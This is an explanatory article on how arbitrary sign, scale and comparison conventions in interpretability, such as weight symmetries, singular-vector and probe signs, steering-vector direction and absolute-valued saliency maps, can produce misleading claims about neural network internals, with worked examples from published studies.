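# How sign, normalization and plotting conventions cause errors in claims about the insides of neural networks

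## What a trained network leaves undetermined

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's outputs fit the training data. Nobody designs how a trained network gets from an input to an output, and interpretability researchers try to find out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines mechanistic interpretability, a branch of this field, as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour. Its findings are statements such as "this neuron responds to French text" or "this part of the network copies a name from earlier in the sentence".

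To make such statements, researchers have to take measurements, which involves choosing a sign, a scale, a set of axes, a baseline or a colour range for a plot. Often the network's behaviour doesn't determine the choice, which is then a convention. For example, 20 °C looks twice as warm as 10 °C, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Both scales are valid, but the ratio depends on which one is used. Some published claims about the insides of neural networks depend on a convention in the same way, and others rest on mistakes in handling signs and scales.

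### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token (a word or piece of a word) in the input text into a vector, a list of numbers that has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The numbers that a text produces inside the network are called its activations. Unlike the weights, they change from text to text.

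Each layer then adds something to the vector. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, layer ℓ computes

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the vector after the attention part has made its addition. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Because every step is an addition, the final vector equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers, and a researcher can ask how much any one component put in.

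The attention part consists of several parallel heads. Each head multiplies every token's vector by three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much of the second token's value the head passes to the first. A fourth matrix, W_O, converts the result into a vector that is added to the residual stream. Heads therefore move information between positions in the text.

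The other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on one position at a time and is made of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries in the vector and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it. The neuron then multiplies its output weights by the result and adds them to the residual stream. Layer normalization brings the vector to a standard size before each part takes it as input. Both Elhage and colleagues and Barez and colleagues leave this step out of their main formulas for simplicity.

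After the last layer a matrix called the unembedding turns the residual stream into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities for the next token: with logits z₁, z₂ and so on, token i gets

p_i = e^{z_i} / Σ_j e^{z_j}.

### What a mechanistic claim asserts

According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a mechanistic explanation identifies what the algorithm is and where in the network it sits. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists three steps that researchers generally follow to reverse-engineer a network: they break it into simpler parts, propose a role for each part, and test the proposals. Researchers can introduce a convention without noticing at any of these steps.

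Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that claims of this kind are causal and need evidence strong enough to support a causal claim. Their example is refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. If the activations in some layer predict whether the model will refuse, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable from that layer. If altering those activations also changes the rate of refusal, the researcher may make the stronger claim that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. This still does not show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, because other hypotheses may fit the same measurements equally well. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot tell apart.

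Usually nobody knows how large that class is, but one part of it can be worked out exactly with mathematics. This part consists of the changes to a network's weights that leave its output the same for every input.

### Different weights, same function

A function-preserving transformation changes a network's weights without changing its output for any input. For a language model, the relevant outputs are the token probabilities. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys such transformations. A network with one input x, one hidden neuron and one output is enough to show two of them.

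Let the neuron apply tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1:

y = w₂ · tanh(w₁x).

Suppose a network with one hidden neuron computes w₂ tanh(w₁x). With w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 2 and x = 1, the neuron's activation is tanh(0.5) ≈ 0.46 and the output is about 0.92. If both weights change sign, the activation becomes −0.46, but the output is still −2 × −0.46 ≈ 0.92. The output stays the same at every x because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). One researcher could therefore report that the neuron's activation is positive when x is positive, and another that it is negative, even though both sets of weights compute the same function.

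Next let the neuron apply ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

y = w₂ · relu(w₁x).

In a one-neuron network with output w₂·relu(w₁x), setting w₁ = 1, w₂ = 2 and x = 3 gives an activation of 3 and an output of 6. Multiplying w₁ by 10 and dividing w₂ by 10 raises the activation to 30 but leaves the output at 0.2 × 30 = 6. The output is unchanged for any positive factor c, because relu(cz) = c·relu(z). A measurement of "how strongly the neuron fires" would therefore rise tenfold without any change in what the network does.

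Which weight changes leave a neuron's output the same depends on its activation function. Rescaling the tanh neuron by 10 (w₁ = 5, w₂ = 0.2) changes its output at x = 1 from 0.92 to about 0.20, and flipping the signs of the ReLU neuron's weights changes its output at x = 3 from 6 to 0. Neither change preserves the output of a single neuron with GELU, the smooth relative of ReLU that GPT-2 uses. Zhao and colleagues report theorems showing that, under known conditions, two tanh networks that compute the same function can differ only in the order of their neurons and in sign flips. ReLU networks can have further, hidden symmetries.

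Transformers offer more room. Llama, Gemma and OLMo use gated neurons, which have two sets of input weights and multiply the two readings together. In Llama and OLMo the formula is

activation = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x),

where Swish is another smooth relative of ReLU. Gemma has GELU in place of Swish and is otherwise the same. The neuron then adds this activation times w_out to the residual stream. Flipping the signs of w_in and w_out together changes nothing, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. In an attention head, one can multiply W_Q by any positive number and divide W_K by it, and every dot product of query and key stays as it was.

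Softmax also allows the same constant to be added to every logit without changing the probabilities. If every logit goes up by c, each term e^{z_i} in the formula above is multiplied by e^c, which cancels between numerator and denominator. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and so do logits of 7, 6 and 5. Adding one fixed vector to every row of the unembedding causes such a shift, because it changes all the logits for a given text by the same amount. Knowing that the logit of *Paris* rose by 3 is therefore not enough to tell how the model's predictions changed. If it rose by 3 relative to *Rome*, the odds of *Paris* against *Rome* went up by a factor of e³, about 20.

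### Which measurements survive

The table groups common measurements by how these three transformations affect them. Ablation here means setting one neuron's activation to zero and recording how the output probabilities change.

| Measurement | Flip a tanh or gated neuron | Rescale ReLU or gated neurons by positive factors | Add a constant to all logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | same | same | same |
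| Difference between two logits | same | same | same |
| Effect of ablating the neuron | same | same | same |
| One token's raw logit | same | same | changes |
| Sign of the neuron's activation | changes | same | same |
| Size of the activation, norm of the output weights | same | changes | same |
| Cosine between a gated neuron's w_gate and w_out | changes sign | same | same |
| Cosine between a layer's activations for two inputs | same | changes | same |

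The cosine of the angle between two vectors is a popular measure of similarity, equal to 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Rescaling a neuron can change the cosine between two activation vectors without changing the network's outputs, so the same two inputs can look almost identical or almost unrelated. For example, if a layer of two ReLU neurons gives activations (1, 1) for one input and (1, 0) for another, their cosine is 0.71. Multiplying the first neuron's input weights and bias by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 changes the activations to (10, 1) and (10, 0), whose cosine is 0.995. Rescaling the second neuron instead gives a cosine of 0.10.

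Gerstner and Schütze faced the sign problem when they sorted the neurons of 12 language models by the cosines between each neuron's weight vectors. The flip reverses both w_in and w_out, so the cosine between them keeps its sign, and they used that sign. The cosine between w_gate and w_out changes sign, so they used only its absolute value. An arbitrary sign therefore does not affect their main result, which is that neurons in early-middle layers tend to reinforce the direction they respond to, while those in later layers tend more towards removing it.

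Comparing whole layers can mislead in the same way. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) studies ReLU networks with one hidden layer that solve XOR, the task of detecting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. It describes each network by a table of the inner products between its hidden activations for every pair of input patterns, which neuroscientists also use to compare brains with models. Adding, duplicating and rescaling neurons produced networks that computed exactly the same function but had nearly uncorrelated tables. The paper also reports networks that computed different functions but had highly correlated tables.

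Duplicating neurons also affects ablation results, which limits the claims in the table above. If a neuron is replaced by two copies, each with half the output weight, the network computes the same function, but deleting one copy removes only half of the original neuron's contribution. Ablation effects therefore stay the same under flips and rescalings, but not under every transformation that preserves the function.

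*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) tested how much this matters in full-sized models. Engineers who want to shrink a model often rank its attention heads by gradient, which measures how fast the model's error changes as a head's weights change, and delete the lowest-ranked heads. Kim rescaled the paired matrices inside each head of trained language classifiers, checked that predictions stayed the same, and ranked the heads again. In the median of 66 tests, only one of the top three heads stayed in the top three. Ranking by ablation picked the same three heads every time. In the most extreme case, 22 heads were deleted from a sentiment classifier according to each ranking. The two lists differed in four heads, and the pruned models scored 50.92%, which is close to chance, and 94.84%.

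Kim chose the rescalings deliberately, and the paired matrices in eight publicly released models were already close to balance, needing factors between 0.837 and 1.077 to even them out. This supports the objection that training produces one particular set of weights, not a random pick from all the equivalent ones. Theiss and colleagues give the objection some mathematical support. They show that choosing the network with the smallest weights, among those with the same function, can make the internal geometry unique again, with each feature weighted by its contribution to the function. Raw magnitudes do carry information where training comes near to that choice. Without evidence that it does, the principle in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) applies: a quantity that changes under a function-preserving transformation belongs to the chosen parameters,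 not to the learned function.

Measurements that depend on a convention can still be useful. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, built a replacement for hidden activations that depends only on the network's function near a given input, but found that ordinary hidden activations beat it in five of six detectors for images altered to fool a classifier. Removing the dependence on convention also doesn't guarantee a good measurement. Kim's balanced rankings agreed with each other perfectly but could still single out heads whose removal harmed accuracy.

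### When a convention does harm, and how to class the cases

A convention is harmless as long as everything that depends on it changes with it. For example, a researcher may call the positive side of a tanh neuron the French side. Flipping the neuron's sign also flips the signs of its output weights, so an account that tracks both is still correct. A convention causes errors when another, equally valid choice would have changed the conclusion and the reader doesn't know that anyone made a choice. The reader then mistakes a result of the convention for a fact about the network.

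Papers in this field seldom state the assumptions behind their conclusions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, checked ten mechanistic interpretability papers for a section stating the assumptions behind their causal claims and found none. Two people who coded 30 papers from titles and abstracts also found none. The samples are small and hand-picked, and causal assumptions include more than conventions. Lin and Liu also noticed that when later work uncovers a failure, the field tends to treat it as a "methodological hazard". That label covers very different situations, four of which are worth distinguishing.

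An *acknowledged error* is a mistake in code, a formula or a plot that the people responsible have publicly admitted. For example, Elhage and colleagues published a notice that a bug in their library had distorted one diagram.

A *result that depends on a convention* comes from a correct calculation, but someone has shown that the conclusion changes under another choice that fits the network's behaviour equally well. In an older example, from the theory of training, some researchers argued that networks generalize better when training ends in a flat region, where small changes to the weights barely raise the error. Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017 that rescaling the weights can make a flat region sharp without changing the function the network computes. Armenta cites this as a precedent for his own criticism of hidden activations.

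A *contested result* is one where informed researchers still disagree about the evidence or what it means. For example, researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention patterns explain a model's predictions.

The last class is the *known hazard without a known false publication*. A practice belongs here if mathematics or an experiment has shown that it can mislead, but nobody has traced a particular false claim in print to it. Kim's rescaled heads are an example. The accuracy figures are striking, but Kim produced the failures deliberately and did not overturn a published finding.

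The class applies to a claim, not a whole paper, since a paper can have an acknowledged error in one figure and sound results everywhere else. A correction is also different from a retraction, which requires a retraction notice.

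## Directions whose sign is arbitrary

Flipping a tanh neuron changes the network's weights, but sign errors can also arise when the weights stay the same. Researchers often compute a direction from weights or activations using a method that doesn't determine which end is positive.

### Singular vectors and principal components

The singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of terms of the form s·u·vᵀ, where the singular value s is never negative and the vectors u and v have length 1. Applying one term to an input x gives s·(v·x)·u, which is u multiplied by s and by v·x, the amount of v in the input.

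The two vectors can change sign together:

s·u·vᵀ = s·(−u)·(−v)ᵀ.

If s = 5, u = (0.6, 0.8), v = (1, 0) and the input is x = (3, 0), then v·x = 3 and the output is s(v·x)u = 15 × (0.6, 0.8) = (9, 12). Flipping the signs of both vectors gives v·x = −3 and an output of −15 × (−0.6, −0.8), which is again (9, 12). Flipping only u changes the output to (−9, −12). If the singular values are distinct and nonzero, flipping a pair u and v together is the only change to the singular vectors that leaves the matrix the same. If two singular values are equal, their u vectors and v vectors can also be rotated together.

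A researcher can accidentally flip only one vector of a pair, for example by computing the u vectors from MMᵀ and the v vectors from MᵀM separately, because the two computations set signs independently. Suppose an attention head's v matches text about France and its u raises the logit of *Paris*. If one sign is wrong, the head seems to suppress *Paris* whenever France comes up. This result would look plausible, because models do contain components that lower the right answer's score.

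To interpret a singular vector, researchers multiply it by the unembedding and list the tokens with the highest scores. The tokens with the lowest scores can be meaningful too. In GPT-2 medium, one late attention head has a direction with words about fire at one end and words about ice at the other. In many heads, the first singular vector runs from the most common tokens to the rarest. The sign is arbitrary, so someone who prints only the highest-scoring tokens may report a fire direction or an ice direction for the same weights. Printing both lists avoids this error, because flipping the sign only swaps them.

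Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, met the same ambiguity in the matrix Ω = W_QᵀW_K, which determines how strongly a head attends from one token to another. For a query token's vector a and a key token's vector b, the score before the softmax is

aᵀΩb = Σₖ sₖ · (a·uₖ) · (vₖ·b).

The researchers trained a small model whose features they could observe directly, and rewarded its attention head for attending when one feature was present in the query token and another in the key token. After training, the first feature lined up with a vector u from the decomposition and the second with the matching v. The two cosines were either both positive or both negative, which the researchers attribute to the decomposition's sign ambiguity. They report absolute cosines in their robustness tests.

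This works in their model because every rewarded pair of features raises attention. A head in a real model could also attend less when two features meet, which would give the two cosines opposite signs. Absolute values would hide this difference, but the product of the two cosines would preserve it. Both 0.9 × 0.8 and −0.9 × −0.8 equal 0.72, while 0.9 × −0.8 equals −0.72. The paper's evidence from real models, GPT-2 and Pythia, avoids this problem because it uses whole terms of the sum above, where a joint sign flip cancels.

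The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary. Principal component analysis finds the direction w along which a set of activations varies most, and the activations vary exactly as much along −w. Flipping w mirrors the plot, so if true statements lie on the right in a plot of layer 10 and on the left in a plot of layer 11, the difference may come only from the choice of sign. Software can choose the sign by a rule, such as making the entry with the largest absolute value positive. This makes the result repeatable on the same data, but the sign is still arbitrary, and small changes in the data can flip it. If the two largest entries are 0.50 and −0.49, a little noise can change which has the larger absolute value and so reverse the whole vector.

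### Choosing the true end in contrast-consistent search

In contrast-consistent search (CCS), the sign of the probe's direction determines which answers are labelled true and which false. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to recover what a model has learned about yes-no questions without relying on its answers or on labelled examples. They gave the model each question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", and recorded the activations. They subtracted the average "Yes" activation from the "Yes" set and the average "No" activation from the "No" set, so that the difference between the two words would not dominate. They then trained a linear probe, a small classifier that turns an activation into a number between 0 and 1, which is meant to be the probability that the answer given is true.

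Call the two numbers for a question p₊ (answered "Yes") and p₋ (answered "No"). Training minimizes the average over all questions of

L = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + [min(p₊, p₋)]².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when one of them is close to 0, which stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. To answer a question, the probe averages its two estimates,

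p̃ = ½ · [p₊ + (1 − p₋)],

and checks whether the result is above 0.5.

The loss L does not determine whether a value of p above 0.5 means yes or no. It is zero for p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0, and also for p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1. Replacing every p by 1 − p leaves the loss unchanged if p₊ + p₋ = 1. When the sum is not 1, the first term stays the same but the second can change. For example, p₊ = 0.9 and p₋ = 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while the replacement values, 0.1 and 0.8, give 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, describe this asymmetry as an unmotivated downward bias and use a symmetrized loss instead.

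The bias does not help identify the true answer, because another flip, swapping p₊ and p₋, leaves both terms of the original loss unchanged. That swap moves p̃ from 0.85 to 0.15, which reverses the answer.

Burns and colleagues state that the loss does not determine which sign of the probe's output means "true". In their evaluations, they scored the predictions on each test set under both possible sign assignments and kept the higher accuracy. The probe is trained without labels, but computing the reported accuracy requires them. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) makes the same distinction between unsupervised training and supervised evaluation.

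Keeping the better of accuracy and 1 − accuracy raises the score of a useless probe. Random guesses on 100 questions are right 50% of the time on average, but a single run typically misses 50% by about 4 points in one direction or the other. The rule turns every shortfall into a surplus, so the reported accuracy averages about 54%. For n questions the surplus is roughly 0.4/√n:

| Test questions | Average reported accuracy of random guessing |
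|---|---|
| 10 | 62% |
| 100 | 54% |
| 400 | 52% |

In Burns and colleagues' paper, CCS averaged 71.2% across five models, against 67.2% for the best method that used the models' own answers. Flipping a probe's answers whenever it scores below 50% can't account for that result. Most of the test sets had 400 questions, and a probe with a true accuracy of 70% will almost never score below 50% on that many, so its answers would almost never be flipped. The accuracy gained by flipping matters more for weak results, such as the averages of about 62% for RoBERTa and GPT-J, which may include some datasets near chance.

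The rule is harder to justify for transfer between datasets. Burns and colleagues trained the probe on one dataset, such as product reviews, and tested it on others. If the better labelling is chosen afresh for each test set, a direction that points towards truth on reviews and towards falsehood on news topics counts as a success on both. Researchers testing whether a model has one general truth direction should fix the sign once, on the training data.

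Even with the correct sign, a direction may not represent truth. Farquhar and colleagues proved that for any way of sorting the questions into two groups, some probe reaches the lowest possible loss by predicting that sorting. The proof doesn't show that training finds such a probe, so they ran experiments. In one, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The CCS probes' accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative fell to 50%, and many of the probes predicted the random word perfectly.

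Another of their experiments shows how the choice of sign can interfere with a test. The prompt described a character, Alice, who classifies texts by topic correctly, except for texts about companies, which she always gets wrong. Half of the texts were about companies, so a probe that reproduces Alice's answers has an overall accuracy of 50% with either sign, and overall accuracy can't be used to choose between them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore chose the sign using only the other topics. With that sign, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers on companies.

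The original paper disclosed its convention of better-of-two scoring. Farquhar and colleagues instead reject the paper's larger claim, that consistency identifies what a model knows.

### The two signs of a gated neuron

A gated neuron applies a function to w_gate·x, such as Swish (in SwiGLU) or GELU (in GEGLU), and multiplies the result by w_in·x. Each dot product can be positive or negative, which gives four combinations. Swish is close to zero but slightly negative for negative inputs. For example, Swish(−2) ≈ −0.24, while Swish(2) ≈ 1.76. When w_gate·x is negative, Swish therefore produces a small activation with the opposite sign to w_in·x.

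Tools that display neurons usually list the texts with the strongest activations. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) present a tool that keeps a separate list for each combination of signs. They ran the language model OLMo-7B on 45,734 texts and stored the 16 strongest examples per list. One neuron they inspected in the last layer has output weights that point towards the token *again*, while both sets of input weights point the opposite way.

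| Gate | Input | Activation if the readings are ±2 and ±3 | What Gerstner and Schütze found for the *again* neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | 5.28 | no clear pattern |
| + | − | −5.28 | next word is often an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "later" |
| − | + | −0.72 | no clear pattern |
| − | − | 0.72 | "again" is often the next word or a plausible one, for instance after "once" |

The last row shows the pattern that explains the neuron's behavior. When *again* is already likely, both readings are negative, so their product is positive and the neuron adds more of *again*. These activations are much smaller than those in the first row, so a list of the strongest positive activations would have missed them. Adding the strongest negative activations to the list wouldn't have helped, because those come from the second row. The researchers picked out this one neuron by hand, so we can't infer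 from it how common such cases are.

The sign of the input reading in this table is a convention, because flipping both w_in and w_out reverses it without changing the function the network computes. This flip swaps the first two rows and also the last two, and a list of the strongest positive activations then shows different texts. The sign of the gate is not arbitrary, because Swish(−z) is not −Swish(z). Keeping all four lists protects against both problems, because a flip then changes only their labels.

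### Steering vectors

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) distinguishes between using a direction to separate activations into two classes (probing) and moving an activation along it so that the model treats a statement as having the opposite value (intervention). Directions used for intervention are often called steering vectors.

A simple way to make one is to subtract average activations:

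v = average over examples with the behaviour − average over examples without it.

The researcher then adds a multiple of v to the residual stream. The order of the subtraction determines the sign of v, so swapping the two sets gives −v. A "refusal vector" from one codebase may therefore increase refusals while a vector of the same name from another reduces them. This difference is easy to see in the outputs.

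A sign can be right on average but wrong for particular inputs, which is harder to notice. Suppose a vector changes the logit of the intended answer, relative to the alternative, by +3, +2, +2, −1 and −1 on five prompts. The average effect is +1, but two of the five prompts moved the wrong way. Reversing the vector would push the other three the wrong way, so no single sign suits all five. One possible cause is that the answer showing the behaviour is always labelled "(A)" in the examples used to compute the vector. The vector may then also encode a preference for "(A)", which can push the model away from the behaviour on prompts where that answer is labelled "(B)". Reports should give the share of inputs that moved the wrong way alongside the average.

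### Moving directions between checkpoints

Researchers sometimes compute a direction in one checkpoint (a saved version of a model's weights) and apply it in another. For many current models this brings in thousands of further signs, as Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, shows. RMSNorm, the form of normalization in Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, turns entry i of the residual stream into

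γᵢ · hᵢ / √(average of all h²),

where γᵢ is a learned gain. (A tiny constant that prevents division by zero is left out.) Squares ignore signs. One can therefore reverse the sign of, say, entry 17 in everything that writes to the residual stream and in every matrix that reads from it, and the outputs stay the same. The entries can also change places, provided each gain moves with its entry. A reordering combined with sign flips is called a signed permutation. With 4,096 entries there are 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ sign patterns for every ordering.

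Full layer normalization subtracts the average first, which rules out flipping the signs of individual entries separately. With all gains equal to 1, RMSNorm turns (3, 1) into (1.34, 0.45) and (3, −1) into (1.34, −0.45), so flipping the second entry's sign changes only the sign of the second output. Layer normalization turns both inputs into (1, −1), so the flip is lost. It allows entries to be reordered, but the only sign flip it allows is of all entries at once, with the learned bias flipped too. When Sweeney applied permitted changes to seven models, no logit moved by more than 0.00013. Separate sign flips in GPT-2, which uses layer normalization, moved logits by as much as 105.8.

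If the signs of some coordinates are flipped in a model's weights, the same entries of a steering vector must be flipped too. For example, suppose the steering vector is (3, 2, 2, 1) and a second copy of the model has the middle two coordinates flipped. The correct vector for the copy is (3, −2, −2, 1). Its cosine with the original is (9 − 4 − 4 + 1)/18 = 0.11, so a researcher who uses the original vector on the copy steers it in an almost unrelated direction. If the signs are random, the average cosine is zero.

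Sweeney measured the damage with an adapter, a small set of weight changes trained for one task, here judging whether film reviews are positive. He scrambled the residual stream of Qwen2.5-1.5B with a known signed permutation and moved the adapter into the scrambled copy in three ways:

| Adapter in the scrambled copy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reordered, with signs | 0.944 |
| Reordered, without signs | 0.523 |
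| Copied unchanged | 0.622 |
| No adapter | 0.525 |

The adapter scored 0.945 in the original model. Leaving out the signs therefore removed the whole benefit, even though every entry was in the right place. In a similar test on TinyLlama, steering vectors for sentiment, sycophancy and refusal had almost exactly the same effects after being moved with their signs.

These scramblings are deliberate, whereas ordinary fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) mostly leaves the entries where they were. Sweeney compared several base models with their fine-tuned descendants and found that 96.2% to 100% of entries matched the same entry in the other model, with a positive sign. Copying the vector unchanged is a sensible default for such pairs.

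No signed permutation of the whole residual stream, however, carried over well between models from separate training runs. Between Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, only 28 of 896 entries had a stable match, 10 of them with a negative sign. Sweeney checked those 10 by changing the matched entries in both models and comparing how the logits shifted. At the largest change, the shifts had an average correlation of 0.185 with the fitted sign and −0.010 without it, so the signs are real, but the matches are weak. A large number of negative signs is not evidence of a true match by itself, because about half of the fitted signs were negative even after Sweeney had shuffled the data to destroy any true match.

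### Anchoring a sign

A direction's sign becomes meaningful when a researcher ties it to something outside the calculation, most simply a set of labelled examples. The researcher sets some examples aside, flips the direction if it scores below 50% on them, and then measures accuracy on different examples without flipping it again. This takes few labels. If a probe with the correct sign is right 70% of the time, 21 independent questions are enough to identify that sign about 97% of the time.

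Burns and colleagues also propose a way to identify the false group without labels. If the probe puts two statements in opposite groups, one should be true and the other false. Joining them with "and" must then give a false statement, so the group in which the probe puts the joined statement is the false one. They say this works in principle, and it depends on the model handling "and" correctly.

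If a direction is supposed to influence the output, its effect on a named logit is a better way to choose its sign. The researcher adds a small amount of the vector and calls that direction positive if this raises, say, the logit of *Paris* relative to *Rome*. Comparing two logits cancels any constant added to all of them, which softmax ignores. With singular vectors, a researcher who flips the sign of u must also flip v. Taking absolute values, as some saliency maps do, avoids the choice of sign but discards the difference between raising a score and lowering it.

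So far, no false published claim appears to have been traced to a flipped singular vector. Franco and colleagues describe the ambiguity but name no result that it reversed, and Sweeney's worst failures come from models that he scrambled himself.

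## Saliency maps with the sign removed

A saliency map scores each pixel of an image for its importance to a network's output. The sign of the score usually has a meaning, unlike the sign of a singular vector, which is arbitrary. In many maps, a positive score means that the pixel raised the logit of a class and a negative score means that it lowered it. Researchers often remove the sign by taking absolute values before they plot or compare the maps. In 2018 this step contributed to a finding that saliency maps hardly change when random weights replace a network's learned ones.

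The simplest saliency map is the gradient, which measures how fast the class's logit changes as each pixel gets brighter. The gradient depends only on the function the network computes, so flipping or rescaling neurons, as in the examples above, does not change it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call this property implementation invariance. The problems in 2018 came from how researchers processed and compared the finished maps.

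### Randomizing the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced a simple test in the 2018 workshop paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. They used a trained network to compute a saliency map for an image, then replaced the weights of the last layer with random numbers and recomputed the map. They went on to randomize the next layer down, recomputing the map each time, until no learned weights remained. A map that stays the same throughout can't reveal much about what the network has learned. They ran the test on Inception v3, which classifies photographs, and on two small networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset.

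To compare two maps, they ranked the pixels of each by score and computed Spearman's correlation, the ordinary correlation applied to ranks. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. They reported that maps from random networks looked like maps from trained ones and correlated with them. They conjectured that the maps mostly show low-level features such as edges, which a network's architecture can pick up even with random weights.

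### Integrated gradients and the black pixels

Sundararajan and Taly (2018) disputed this for integrated gradients in *A Note About*. They had helped invent the method, so they had a stake in the answer, but anyone can check their argument with arithmetic.

Integrated gradients compares an image x with a baseline x′, often a completely black image. The score of pixel i is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα,

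where F is the logit of the class. The integral fades the picture in from black to full brightness and averages the pixel's gradient along the way. The factor in front multiplies this average by the amount the pixel itself changed.

For example, let F = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 4x₃, with a black baseline of (0, 0, 0) and an image of (0.5, 1, 0). The gradients are constant, so the scores are 1.5, −2 and 0. They add up to −0.5, which is the difference between F at the image and F at the baseline, and this holds for integrated gradients in general. The third pixel gets zero although it has the largest weight, because it is black in both pictures. (A different baseline would put the zeros elsewhere.)

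Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. With a black baseline, these pixels score exactly zero in every network, trained or random, which distorts comparisons between maps once the signs are removed. Suppose an image has ten pixels, eight of them black. A trained network gives the other two pixels scores of 3 and −1, while a random network gives them −2 and 4. The two maps have opposite signs at both pixels, and Spearman's correlation between the maps is −1. After taking absolute values, the maps still rank these two pixels in opposite order, but the eight zeros now share the lowest rank in both maps, which raises the correlation to 0.98.

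In a large image, let a fraction z of the pixels be zero in both maps, and let all the other scores be positive and unrelated. The correlation is then

ρ = 3z / [3z + (1 − z)²].

This gives 0.86 for z = 0.5 and 0.98 for z = 0.8. Sundararajan and Taly found the same effect in simulation, where two vectors that were zero at the same half of their positions and had random positive values elsewhere had a correlation above 0.8. The near-perfect correlations on MNIST could therefore have arisen without any similarity between the networks.

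They then repeated the test on 50 MNIST images and changed the comparison.

| How they compared the maps | Correlation once the weights were random |
|---|---|
| Absolute values, all pixels | nearly 1 |
| Absolute values, only pixels that are not black | about 0.4 |
| Signs kept, all pixels | 0.0 |

In the last row, the correlation falls to zero even though the black pixels are included. When the scores keep their signs, the black pixels' zeros rank between the negative and positive scores. If positive and negative scores are about equally common, a black pixel's rank is close to the average rank of the other pixels, so the shared zeros no longer create agreement. The black pixels therefore inflate the correlation only when absolute values are taken.

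The 0.4 in the middle row comes from the image, not from a trace of the trained network. In a random network the integral is effectively a random number, so each score is the pixel's brightness times a random number. Bright pixels therefore tend to get larger scores, positive or negative, whatever the weights are. Sundararajan and Taly multiplied images by pairs of unrelated random vectors and found an average correlation of 0.424 between the absolute values of the products. On this measure, then, a correlation of 0.42, not 0, indicates no relationship between the networks. Keeping the signs also removes this baseline correlation, because brightness affects only the size of a score.

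The reply covered only integrated gradients on MNIST, although its authors suspected that the same choices mattered elsewhere. They also stressed that they had not shown saliency maps to be trustworthy.

### What survived in the conference version

According to a note now in the workshop paper's abstract, a longer paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), subsumes it and addresses the concerns of Sundararajan and Taly. The longer paper plots correlations with and without absolute values side by side and shows some maps in two colours, one for positive scores and one for negative scores.

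For integrated gradients on photographs, the correlation of signed values dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The correlation of absolute values stayed high, as did two measures of visual similarity. In one example, the outline of a bird was still recognizable after several blocks of layers had been randomized. Few pixels in a photograph exactly match the baseline, so shared zeros can't explain much of this. The more likely reason is the factor x_i − x′_i, which makes any map that contains it resemble the image.

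The workshop paper's claim about integrated gradients on MNIST is a *result that depends on a convention*, because the correlations were computed correctly but the conclusion reverses when the signs are kept. It is not a retraction, or an acknowledged error, since the note in the abstract does not describe the absolute values as a mistake.

Absolute values are still the right choice for asking whether a doctor or an engineer who sees only unsigned maps could tell a trained network from a random one. The answer depends on how similar the unsigned maps are. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that looking at the pictures is not enough to tell the networks apart, but they did not test this on viewers. Sundararajan and Taly also called for more work on how people read these maps.

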